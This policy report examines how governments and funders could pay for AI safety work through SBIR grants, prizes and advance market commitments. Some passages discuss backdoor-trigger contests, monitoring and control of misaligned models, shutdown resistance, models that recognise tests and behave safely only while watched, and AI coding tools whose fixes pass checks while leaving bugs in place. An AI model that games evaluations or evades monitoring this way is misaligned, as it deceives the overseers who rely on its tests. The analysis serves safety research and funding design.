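Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 30 September 2025, and agencies stopped making new awards for more than six months (Mondaq, *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*). A start-up counting on a second-stage award that winter might have had to lay off the staff who had done the first-stage work. On 13 April 2026, President Trump signed a renewal that lasts until 30 September 2031 and lets agencies carry unspent money from fiscal year 2026 into 2027.

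The new law (Congressional Record, 2026) makes agencies look more closely at applicants' foreign ties and limit how many proposals a firm can submit per year, call or topic. It also creates awards of up to $30 million for firms that have already won a second-stage award. Firms must match the money in full with new private capital or with funding from other government programmes. Only agencies with large SBIR budgets can offer these awards.

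### Which awards make a difference?

The Energy Department's competitions provide unusually good evidence. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would win. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compares firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which should have been very similar apart from the award. A first-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), reports a rise from 10 percent to 19 percent.

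The gains from an award were larger for firms that were short of money, which suggests that the money itself mattered. Howell thinks the effect probably wasn't due to investors treating the award as a seal of approval.

Howell's 2019 report uses data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. Its patent figures give more weight to patents that later patents cite.

| Outcome | First-stage award (up to $150,000) | Second-stage award (up to $1 million) |
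|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by citations | Up about 250% | Up about 100% |
| Employees | Up 19% | No significant effect |
| Payroll | Up 29% | No significant effect |
| Revenue | Up 15% | No significant effect |
| Average wages | Up 11% | No significant effect |

The patent estimates imply that a first-stage award produces about 30 extra weighted patents, while a second-stage award, which costs almost seven times as much, produces about 20. That is about ten times as many per dollar for the first stage. But the size of the effect is doubtful, since the National Academies describe the 2017 study as finding an increase of "at least 30 percent".

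The second-stage results come from a weaker method. Each competition had too few applicants for a comparison around the cutoff, so Howell compared all the winners with all the losers. The winners were probably better firms to begin with, which should have made the awards look more effective than they were. The awards still showed no significant effect on growth, which is discouraging, although a modest effect could be hard to detect.

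The larger awards may have disappointed mainly because many of the most promising firms did not want them, an explanation Howell offers in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for a second award, and a disproportionate number of those had raised venture capital. The rules seem to have deterred them, because a firm could not be more than half owned by investors or change its business strategy, even if it had learned in the first stage that customers wanted something different.

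Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong compared conventional and open SBIR competitions at the US Air Force. The conventional competitions had very specific topics, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 the Air Force also held open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it would need. Winning an open competition increased a firm's chances of raising venture capital and of having its technology adopted by the military. It also led to more patents and more original ones. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes.

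Open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of defence contracts, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. Open awards did more even for firms that applied to both kinds of competition, and conventional awards increased innovation when the topic was less specific. An official who writes a narrow topic has to know what the military lacks and roughly what would fix it. Under an open topic, the firm can point out a need that the official has missed.

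### Firms that live on awards

Some firms, which critics call "SBIR mills", win so many awards that research for the government becomes their business. In Howell's data, 71 percent of firms applied only once, but seven companies each submitted more than 50 applications. Each earlier award reduced the next one's effect on patents by 20 percent. If that decline compounds, an award to a firm that has already won ten has about a tenth of the effect of an award to a newcomer.

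Older studies also found problems. According to the National Academies, Lerner found that SBIR winners from the mid-1980s grew faster than similar firms, but only if they had no earlier awards. Wallsten compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants from the early 1990s. He found no effect on employment, and the awards displaced the firms' own research spending.

Cohen et al. (2026), in *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, defend repeat winners, especially in defence. A small firm may need several contracts to learn how to follow secrecy rules and work with military laboratories and large contractors, and the government benefits from having experienced firms available. They report that firms in the Defense Department's programmes attract more than four dollars of other defence funding for each dollar the programmes give them. That shows the department finds these firms useful, but a firm that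 is good at winning defence contracts would probably have won some of that money anyway.

Senator Joni Ernst, who sponsored the 2026 renewal, agrees with the critics. She told the Senate that the programmes had favoured "a few large companies over truly small businesses", according to the Congressional Record's *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026). The new law limits proposals, and the SBA has also proposed a stricter revenue test in *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization for Firms that Receive Funding* (2026), due to take effect on 15 November 2026. In fiscal year 2027, firms with more than 25 second-stage awards in five years must show that at least 33 percent of their revenue comes from sources other than first- and second-stage awards, rising to 50 percent the year after. A firm that fails can't apply for new first-stage awards for a year.

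The threshold is high enough that a firm could collect 25 second-stage awards of $1 million each without facing the test. Other government contracts also count as outside revenue, so a firm can pass without any private customers. This is an advantage for AI assurance, because a test that counted only private sales would push firms to sell to the developers they are supposed to judge.

### What does an assurance firm need besides money?

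An assurance firm can't buy an unreleased frontier model to experiment on, as an energy start-up can buy a solar panel. Even a developer that hires the firm may let it prompt the model but not inspect the model's internal workings. A start-up with $2 million in the bank could therefore still lack a suitable model to test. Open-weight models are enough for early experiments, but they usually lag behind the most capable systems. An agency could negotiate access for all its award winners at once, which would also make it harder for a developer to shut out a firm that criticizes it.

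An assurance firm also needs to be independent of its clients. A company that pays for an audit usually hopes to pass it, and a firm that gets 60 percent of its revenue from one developer will hesitate to publish a damning report. Public money makes the firm less dependent on that client, but the usual measures of success in SBIR don't account for independence. Cohen et al. count it as a success that the National Science Foundation's winners are more likely than other firms to attract private capital or be acquired. But if a frontier developer acquired an assurance firm, the public would lose an independent tester, even though the firm's founders might do very well.

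Demand is also uncertain. Banks and hospitals will probably pay to avoid everyday errors they could be sued for. Nobody has a similar reason to buy a test for rare, catastrophic behaviour unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer asks for the result. A firm that built an excellent test two years before anyone asked for it could go bankrupt waiting. This is a familiar weakness of SBIR. Cohen et al. say the hardest point is often after the second stage, when a firm has to find a customer or investor.

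It is hard to tell how much SBIR money has reached AI assurance. Cohen et al. complain that agencies often lack reliable data linking awards to technologies, and the new fields that Congress added to the SBIR database record the type of award but not its subject. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced a dedicated £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025 to help develop new ways of testing AI systems.

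### A staged programme for AI assurance

An American agency could run a programme like the one below under existing SBIR law, because both kinds of award are smaller than the current ceilings. The sums are illustrative.

| Stage | What the government pays | What the firm must show |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 20 awards of $250,000, for nine months | Its tool finds at least eight of ten faults that the agency has planted in open-weight models, with few false alarms |
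| Development | 5 awards of $1.5 million, for 18 months | A separate team gets the same results when it uses the tool on a commercial model |
| Purchase | Contracts with 2 firms, each worth $2 million a year for three years | The tool keeps working as developers release new models |

The first two stages would cost $12.5 million, slightly less than the British fund, and the contracts would cost another $12 million. Suppose five of the original 20 ideas are good, and four of those pass the first test along with one bad idea. The two rounds of awards would then produce four working tools at about $3.1 million each. Giving all 20 firms both awards would produce five tools at $7 million each.

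A tool that passes the first test by finding planted faults may still miss real ones. A model that learned during training to deceive people might hide the deception differently from a model that engineers altered on purpose. The agency should vary the kinds of faults it plants and keep them secret.

The Air Force results favour a broad call for proposals. The agency could ask for anything that would help an official decide whether an AI system is safe to use. But firms would probably mostly propose tools they could also sell to businesses, so the agency should hold a separate call for tests of catastrophic behaviour and let applicants choose the method.

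Applications should be short. Howell reports that an SBIR application can occupy one or two employees full-time for two months. The average Energy Department competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. If each applicant assigned one employee for two months, at $10,000 a month, the applicants would together spend about $130,000 for every $150,000 award.

Firms that pass the first test should be free to change their plans. AI developers could release several new models during the 27 months of the first two stages, and a firm held to its original proposal might finish developing a test for systems no longer in use. An agency can also save time by letting firms that already have a working tool skip the first stage. The renewed law allows this at several agencies, including the Energy Department and NASA.

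To protect its independence, each second-stage winner could agree to take no more than a quarter of its revenue from any one developer. This might be impossible for a firm with only two or three clients, so the agency could phase in the limit. The contract could also give the government the right to keep using the tool if a developer bought the firm.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious buyer for tests of frontier models. But the two contracts would cost $4 million a year, or 40 percent of the $10 million that Congress appropriated for CAISI's work in fiscal year 2026. Other agencies would need to share the cost, and those that use AI in hospitals or benefit offices have good reason to. They would be free to buy nothing, which an advance market commitment would not allow, so firms would still risk building a good test that no agency wanted. An agency could reduce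 that risk by bringing in the officials who would use the test at the first stage, and by asking them before the second stage which results would persuade them to buy it.

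## When do prizes work for safety research?

A staged grant programme pays for every firm's first attempt, whether or not it works. A prize pays only for success and leaves entrants to cover the cost of their attempts, so it depends on conditions that a grant does not require.

Delaney's *AI safety prizes* mentions a contest that suited a prize unusually well. Jane Street, a trading firm, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could work out the secret trigger that changed the behaviour of an open-weight model. The goal was specific, and answers were easy to check because anyone could test a proposed trigger on the model. Nobody could have named the winner in advance. Entrants started from a finished model instead of training their own, so most could afford to take part.

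### Which safety problems fit?

Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a solution to the alignment problem in enough detail for a prize. He thinks policy research is a poor fit too, because judging an idea can be harder than having it. He is more hopeful about AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. A sponsor could ask entrants to build a supervisor from a weak model, and pay if it caught a stronger model's malicious actions with a given reliability and computing budget. He thinks the best candidates are devices for verifying how computing hardware is being used, since engineers can specify those in detail. Even then, a funder with an obvious favourite can give that team a grant instead.

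Most famous prizes were for engineering. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), a small dataset, includes the Orteig Prize, which Charles Lindbergh won for flying across the Atlantic, and DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Judges could see whether the plane had landed or the car had finished. Mathematical proofs are also checkable, but they can still be hard to find. By 2022, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Problems, each worth $1 million since 2000.

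The dataset took 10 to 12 hours to compile and probably over-represents successful prizes, which are easier to remember. Rethink Priorities, a research group that looked briefly at alignment prizes in 2022, cites work by the historian Zorina Khan suggesting that many historical prizes achieved less than people believe.

### Early alignment contests

The AI Alignment Prize paid for written work on alignment. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *Announcement* that the first round drew more than 40 entries at the end of 2017, and that they had paid six winners a total of $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. According to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a short history of the contest, entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, and the four rounds paid about $50,000 in total.

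Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement*, their post on the fourth round, that the prize wasn't worth continuing in its current form. One of the organisers added in the comments that nobody would do good safety research just for a chance at $5,000. Readers disagreed about whether the prize had produced any new work. One researcher said that without it she would probably have written an essay on her research agenda much later or not at all. Others thought that most winners would have done the same work anyway, and that newcomers had stopped entering because they couldn't compete with established researchers. If so, the contest didn't meet the condition that the winner be hard to predict.

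In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report honestly what it knows. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies. ARC wanted a strategy for which it could think of no counterexample, even in situations that might never come up. That gave entrants a clearer target than "good work on alignment", although ARC's staff had to look for the counterexamples.

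The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Holden Karnofsky's proposals earned a further $15,000 prize in the first batch, but ARC withheld it because he sat on its board. Nobody received $50,000. ARC later published a paper on a different open problem that it considered central to its approach, so the contest had not settled the question.

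The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began later in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. This was easier to measure because the organisers could run each task on models of different sizes. They offered $250,000, including a $100,000 grand prize, but awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. Still larger models later did well on several of the winning tasks, so some of the weaknesses entrants had found were temporary.

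The AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on either of two problems: preventing an AI system from competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting, and building a system that doesn't resist being shut down. Open Philanthropy supported the contest with a $75,000 grant. The contest received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes worth $61,000 in total, plus five honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

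The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for two theorems about why shutdown is hard and a proposal for training systems to accept it. A judge called his entry "a great start", and Thornley said he planned to continue the work. Another prize went to a paper that used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. The paper probably wasn't written for the contest, and one of its authors got no money because he had advised the contest.

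### Paying for tests instead of solutions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran SafeBench, a competition for benchmarks that measure risks from AI. The center's *SafeBench competition announcement* gave entrants 11 months and promised a fixed set of prizes to the best entries. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its results were to evaluate. The center's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports nearly 100 submissions and names the eight winners.

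| Contest | Largest prize offered | Largest prize paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge | $50,000 | $20,000 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $100,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | $100,000 | $16,000 | $66,000 |
| SafeBench | $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

SafeBench paid in full because it had promised to reward the best entries regardless of their quality. The other three reserved their largest prizes for a breakthrough that no entrant made. This protected the sponsors' money, but entrants who notice that top prizes usually go unpaid will value the next one less.

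One SafeBench winner, Cybench, consists of 40 professional-level hacking tasks. Anthropic and the American and British AI safety institutes had already used it to evaluate models before it won. That is better evidence of usefulness than there is for any of the earlier contests, although this early use means the prize doesn't deserve all the credit for the benchmark.

None of these contests could have financed the research it rewarded. SafeBench paid about $2,500 per entry, and the AI Alignment Awards paid about $560. Either amount might cover a few days of work, so entrants needed a salary, a grant or free time.

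Much larger prizes might attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. Rethink Priorities guessed that a reasonably successful contest with a $1 billion prize might attract 175,000 hours of research. If someone won, the research would cost about $5,700 an hour. A $100 million prize that attracted the same effort would cost a tenth as much. These figures rest on a rough comparison with the Millennium Problems, and Rethink Priorities thought the bigger obstacle was finding a question worth that much money. It also reported an observation from past Center for AI Safety contests that researchers are more likely to enter if the topic is already part of mainstream research.

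### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best test of a large government prize in a field close to AI safety is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that find and fix security flaws in widely used software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the contest in detail in *SoK*. They include organisers and members of the winning team, so they had excellent access but weren't independent.

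DARPA paid in stages. DARPA (2024) announced that the seven best teams in the semifinal would receive $2 million each. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, got its $2 million to refine its entry, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. Each finalist also received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits for the final. Finalists therefore didn't have to finance two years of work in the hope of winning, although all 42 semifinalists had to reach the semifinal before these awards were made.

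The stages also let DARPA correct its mistakes. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for fixing a flaw only if it had also found an input that triggered it. DARPA dropped this rule because it penalised systems that were good at fixing flaws but bad at finding them. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes three unscored rounds before the scored final.

The scoring in the final reflected how much time a submission would save a software developer. A correct fix earned 3 to 6 points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned 1 or 2. Correctly judging whether an automated bug report was genuine earned up to 1 point. Teams could also link findings about the same flaw, which gained them up to 7 points if they were right and lost them up to 7 if they were wrong. A last-minute submission was worth half as much as an immediate one, except for these links.

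Inaccurate teams lost some of their points. Zhang and colleagues give a reduction of 6 percent for a team that was right half the time and 13 percent for one that was right 40 percent of the time. This fits a rule under which a team with accuracy *r* keeps a share of its points equal to

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

The penalty for wrong fixes is mild until accuracy gets quite low, and DARPA meant it to leave room for experiments. Suppose a team has one correct fix worth 6 points and another that it thinks has a one-in-four chance of being right. If it submits both, it gets about 5.6 points if the second is wrong and 12 if the second is right. That averages about 7.2, more than the 6 points from the first fix alone, so the team should submit both. But a volunteer who maintains the software might not want fixes that are wrong three times in four.

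DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86 percent, up from 37 percent in the semifinal) and fixed 43. The average cost was about $152 per task. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, though Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori won $1.5 million. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty. Including the semifinal awards, DARPA paid the finalists $22.5 million and added $1.4 million for teams that got their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Representatives of the top three told CyberScoop that they would put most of their winnings into more research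 or look for ways to commercialise their systems.

A grant panel might well have picked Team Atlanta, but it would probably have overlooked Fuzzing Brain, which came fourth. Fuzzing Brain was one of the smallest finalists and had AI write over 90 percent of its code.

### Duplicated work and secrecy

The finalists repeated much of each other's work. All seven ran many copies of a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until it crashes. They also all wrote code to recognise duplicate findings and built similar loops for proposing and testing fixes. Some duplication is useful because rivals may solve a problem in different ways, but researchers learn little from a seventh version of the same infrastructure.

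Rivals also have little reason to warn each other about problems. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early in the final and then stopped scoring. Zhang and colleagues think Wireshark, a program whose test files took up about a terabyte of disk space, probably caused this. A team that foresaw the problem could only have hurt its own chances by warning the others.

To address secrecy, DARPA had all seven finalists' systems released as open-source software at the end, four of them on the day it announced the results. Others can build on the work, but the release came too late to save the teams any effort. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results, or even for promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found. For example, if DARPA had required the finalists to publish their semifinal systems before collecting their $2 million, they could all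 have started the second year from the best parts of every system. Some teams might have held back their best ideas until the final, so a sponsor would have to make the early prizes large enough to discourage that.

### Can entrants win without solving the problem?

The most serious objection to prizes is that entrants will aim at whatever the sponsor measures, which may differ from what the sponsor wants. A contest to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make weapons could reward a model that refuses every question about chemistry. This can happen even when entrants are honest, because an automated search for a higher score will find such shortcuts.

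The Cyber Challenge shows how large the gap can be. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave its planted flaws to two AI tools and had experts read the fixes that passed every automatic check. One tool was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, and the other was a simple bug-fixing agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. The experts rejected 20 of 53 fixes by Claude Code and 26 of 57 by the other agent. Some of the rejected fixes stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, which left the underlying error in place. Another stopped an image program from crashing but made it draw the edges of pictures in the wrong colours.

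Most finalists had a smaller share of bad fixes than these two tools. Theori and Fuzzing Brain had a much larger share, with only 32 and 23 percent of their fixes accepted, mainly because they submitted bursts of invalid fixes on one or two challenges. For the top two teams, 16 to 21 percent of fixes were wrong. Both teams tested their fixes against several crash-causing inputs, and the winner also had a language model assess whether each fix addressed the real cause. A sponsor that paid for every fix that passed the automatic checks would still have bought many bad ones, and most work in AI safety is harder to check than software.

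A high score may also reflect reliable engineering rather than progress in research. Zhang and colleagues found that a single standard technique could handle about half of the planted flaws, and that a system which applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta led by a wide margin mostly because its system kept running. That reliability was useful to DARPA, which wanted tools that work outside a laboratory, but a sponsor looking for new ideas about deception in AI could end up paying for routine engineering such as disk management.

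AI safety prizes face a further difficulty because a model may detect that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. One SafeBench winner measures related abilities with over 13,000 questions that test a model's knowledge of itself and its situation. If a prize goes to the team whose model never tries to disable its monitoring during a trial, a model that detects the trial could leave the monitoring alone until the trial ends. An unsafe system could then win without the team or the sponsor knowing.

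### Judges, hidden tests and attackers

A sponsor can ask experts to judge the entries. Experts can spot a wrong fix that passes every automatic check, and they can recognise a good idea that nobody thought to measure. But grant panels often disagree about which proposals are better, and there is no reason to expect prize panels to agree more. Delaney adds that entrants may write what they think the judges want to hear. In the AI Alignment Awards, one judge wrote that an $11,000 winner's proposal wasn't "particularly promising", but praised its grasp of the problem. That is a sensible reason to encourage someone, but next year's entrants would find it hard to plan for.

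Judging is also slow, but manageable if an automatic check comes first. Zhang and colleagues spent about one person-week checking the fixes from each of the two tools. Spending a few weeks of expert time before paying out $4 million seems well worthwhile.

Hidden tests make it harder to prepare for the exact questions. DARPA had most of the flaws in its contest written specially, so that language models could not have seen them in training, and it cut the competing systems off from the internet except for approved services. The test must also be long enough that someone who guesses is unlikely to pass. If a prize requires entrants to say whether each of ten models is deceptive, and the pass mark is eight, a guesser has a 5.5 percent chance of passing, so five or six of every 100 guessers will pass on average. With 100 models and a pass mark of 80, the chance is less than one in a billion.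 Making that many test models is feasible, since Poser, another SafeBench winner, contains 324 pairs in which one model is aligned and the other is deceptive.

Keeping the test secret doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. The image program's colours would have been wrong whether or not the team had seen the test beforehand. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

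An adversarial trial pays some teams to defeat the work of others. In a 2025 Amazon tournament, some teams built systems to attack AI coding models and others defended them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amazon gave each team $250,000 in sponsorship and computing credits on top. It evaluated the teams with automated tools and expert reviewers, and penalised defenders that blocked too much, so they could not win by refusing everything. The Cyber Challenge used a milder version of this idea in its final, where a team's fix had to withstand the crash-causing inputs that it and its rivals had found.

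Having attackers test the entries seems the best protection against gaming for work on safeguards and control, because attackers look for the weaknesses that a fixed test leaves out and adapt when the defenders do. But a defence that survives has only beaten the attackers who took part. If the strongest attackers can earn more elsewhere, the sponsor may pay for a weak defence. In theoretical research, an attack means finding a counterexample. ARC's contest worked this way, except that ARC did most of the attacking itself. It could have paid outsiders for counterexamples too.

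In a prize for a safeguard or a deception detector, a sponsor could use a hidden test to choose finalists, pay attackers to try to break their entries, and have judges inspect the winner before releasing the money.

### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The U.S. Senate bill *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) would require the National Science Foundation to set up an AI prize programme within a year. The programme could fund safety contests, since one of its 16 eligible categories covers problems with AI itself, including robustness, interpretability, transparency and safety. The foundation would have to run a contest on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner, but would not have to run one on safety.

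Each challenge would need a specific, well-defined problem statement, and the foundation would have to publish targets, success measures and the procedure for checking results. These requirements rule out a vague prize for solving alignment but would suit a contest for finding planted faults in models. Publishing the measures makes them easier to game, but the bill doesn't appear to require the foundation to publish the test questions, so a hidden test should still be possible. The bill also allows multi-stage contests and non-cash awards, which could include computing time.

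Every winner would receive at least $1 million, and awards could exceed $50 million under the conditions of an existing law on federal prizes. The minimum makes sense for a contest like the Cyber Challenge but is too high for smaller ones. The eight SafeBench winners would have cost at least $8 million instead of $250,000. The foundation also couldn't test an uncertain measure in a $50,000 contest before staking millions on it, though it could test the measure without a prize. Winners would have to be American companies, citizens or permanent residents, which would exclude many safety researchers.

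The bill sets aside no money, but the foundation could ask other agencies, companies and nonprofits to contribute. The judges could come from the private sector.

The bill's sponsors include Republicans and Democrats in both chambers, according to a summary in *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Cory Booker's office. One of them, Jay Obernolte, also sponsored the bill to fund the AI standards centre. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI* notes that an earlier version, introduced in 2024, failed to advance in either chamber. The new bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

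## Could governments promise in advance to buy safety technology?

Suppose a start-up spends $60 million developing a monitor that shows inspectors what the chips in a data centre are doing. Each monitor costs $1,000 to make, and a group of governments wants 100,000 of them. Nobody else wants any, so the governments offer $1,100 each. The start-up would make only $10 million above its manufacturing costs, but it can't get its $60 million back by refusing, so it accepts. Investors who expect this won't fund the project, even if the governments would have paid $3,000 per monitor rather than go without.

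A company may not invest in safety technology if it expects governments to push the price down once the technology exists. Economists call this a hold-up problem. An advance market commitment addresses it by settling the price before the company invests. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the same problem with vaccines for poor countries, where political pressure to cut the price begins once a vaccine exists.

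### How much would a government have to promise?

Suppose the monitor has a 30 percent chance of working. To break even on average, the start-up needs $200 million in revenue after production costs if it succeeds, because 30 percent of $200 million is $60 million. The governments could promise to add $2,000 to the price of each of the first 100,000 monitors, while customers pay the $1,000 production cost. The governments would pay nothing if the project failed, so the promise would cost them $60 million on average.

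The start-up needs more than $200 million under less convenient assumptions. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Net revenue needed on success |
|---|---|
| Original example | $200 million |
| The start-up sees a 20 percent chance that the governments will break their promise | $250 million |
| The monitor has only a 20 percent chance of working | $300 million |
| A second company tries with the same odds, and they split the money if both succeed | $235 million for the two together |
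| The revenue comes five years after the spending, and investors want 15 percent a year | $402 million |

A second company would raise the chance of getting at least one working monitor from 30 to 51 percent, but would double the governments' average payment, to $120 million.

Officials can't see a company's true costs, so they have to guess how much to offer. Kremer and colleagues recommend guessing high when a product's benefits far exceed its cost. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 for a vaccine dose was better than offering $2, even if the lower price carried only a 4 percent risk that companies would refuse. That percentage depends on what donors would do with the savings. The argument also requires a decent estimate of the benefits, which is much easier to make for a vaccine than for a chip monitor.

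### What goes into the contract?

The **specification** sets out what the product must do. It might require the monitor to detect a large training run within a day in 95 percent of trials, without revealing the customer's code. Companies can game a specification just as they can game the goal of a prize.

An independent **judge** decides whether the product meets the specification. The governments in the example shouldn't judge it themselves, because they could save $200 million by rejecting a good monitor. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of paying for results, cites a cautionary example from XPRIZE, which runs large prize contests. XPRIZE changed the rules in the middle of one contest and then awarded no grand prize. Several teams had met the objective criteria, but the judges failed them on subjective ones.

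The **price top-up** is the $2,000 that the governments add to what each customer pays. Making customers pay something tests whether they want the product, which matters most when the technology is far off and nobody can foresee how useful it will be. Kremer and colleagues think this test may be unnecessary for a nearly finished product, because buyers can already see what they would be getting.

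A **quantity cap** of 100,000 monitors limits the governments' bill to $200 million. But a cap and a top-up give a company without competitors little reason to build a big factory. If the company makes 10,000 monitors a year, it collects the full $200 million in ten years, and if it makes 50,000 a year, it collects the same sum in two. The bigger factory costs more and only brings the money sooner. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying a company's share of the fund to the capacity it promises to build.

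A **later price ceiling** limits what the company can charge after the top-ups run out. Without one, the company could take $200 million of public money and then charge a monopoly price. A ceiling slightly above $1,000 for the monitor would let the company keep producing it without pricing out later customers.

Finally, the promise must be **legally enforceable**. A minister's speech won't persuade investors if the next government can ignore it. In the United States, Congress would probably have to set the money aside at the start instead of relying on yearly appropriations. The table shows that if the start-up has one chance in five of not being paid, the governments have to offer $50 million more.

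The governments must also decide whether to reserve money for later suppliers. Competition can hold down prices and protect customers if one factory closes, but sharing the fund weakens the incentive to be first. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design depends heavily on how close a product is to completion. For chip monitors, a second supplier would also prevent a flaw in one company's device from affecting every inspector.

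### Did the vaccine commitment speed up supply?

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. GAVI, an alliance that helps low-income countries obtain vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009 and offered ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 per dose, plus a top-up on the first purchases.

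GAVI expected to need 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the $1.5 billion matched the share of those doses it promised to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million. They later promised more, and the price fell to $2.90. By 2016, the scheme was distributing more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it saved about 700,000 lives.

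The commitment did little to spur the invention of the first vaccines, because versions suited to developing countries were already in late-stage trials when donors made their pledge. Its main purpose was to get companies to build enough manufacturing capacity. It is hard to tell whether the pledge made them do so sooner or mostly paid for doses they would have supplied anyway. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without the commitment or what they would have cost.

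Their best evidence is a comparison of the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccination rates in GAVI countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus rates did, and shortages were less severe. They calculate that 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus one.

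This suggests that the commitment sped up supply, but it is only one comparison, and the two vaccines may have differed in how hard they were to make or how much health ministries wanted them. All three economists also helped design the scheme. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside evaluation of their paper, calls the estimates rough spreadsheet comparisons and recommends checking them further.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance of faster adoption would justify the commitment. This is a good defence of the spending, but it doesn't show that a commitment can produce an invention still far off. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, didn't qualify until 2019, and its development had also received substantial push funding.

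### What has Frontier bought?

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers that includes Stripe and Google, used an advance market commitment for carbon removal, a much less mature technology. It launched in 2022 with a plan to buy about $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) puts the total at $1.8 billion and lists Anthropic among the buyers.

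Frontier's *Progress* reports that by October 2026 the group had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1.84 million tonnes of carbon removal, or about $370 per tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, 5 percent of what they had promised. At the average price, that is worth about $34 million, less than 2 percent of the $1.8 billion.

Many suppliers have years left to deliver, so a low delivery figure isn't yet a failure. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns waste into oil and stores it underground, has until the end of 2030 to remove 122,000 tonnes for $44.2 million (Frontier, 2025). Deliveries are also growing quickly, with about 70 percent of the total arriving after November 2025. But Frontier warns that some suppliers may never deliver, so its contracts are better evidence of demand than of working technology.

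Frontier's larger contracts pay only for the tonnes of carbon removal that suppliers deliver. But it pays some early-stage suppliers in advance, according to Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal?* A government buying safety technology from start-ups might also have to pay some of them in advance.

Frontier has also become more concerned about what happens when its contracts end. It now favours projects with a credible source of later demand, such as a law that requires companies to pay for carbon removal. Without that demand, suppliers have few other buyers. *Reflecting on Progress*, a review of the market in 2025, reports that Microsoft made roughly 90 percent of that year's purchases. An advance market commitment can support a company until a lasting market develops, but the company may close if its customers disappear when the subsidy ends.

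### Which safety products could a government buy?

Some AI safety work leads to products that a supplier can deliver to one customer after another, but much of the field produces knowledge.

| Product | What the government could pay for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Each processor that meets a security standard | Customers may prefer cheaper or faster chips |
| Verification devices | Each device that passes inspection after installation | There may be little demand unless governments agree to inspect data centres |
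| Monitoring tools | Each month that a customer uses the tool | Developers may build their own |
| Evaluation services | Each completed evaluation | Quality is hard to specify, and developers control access to their models |
| Findings and methods | One public release | Others can copy them almost for free |

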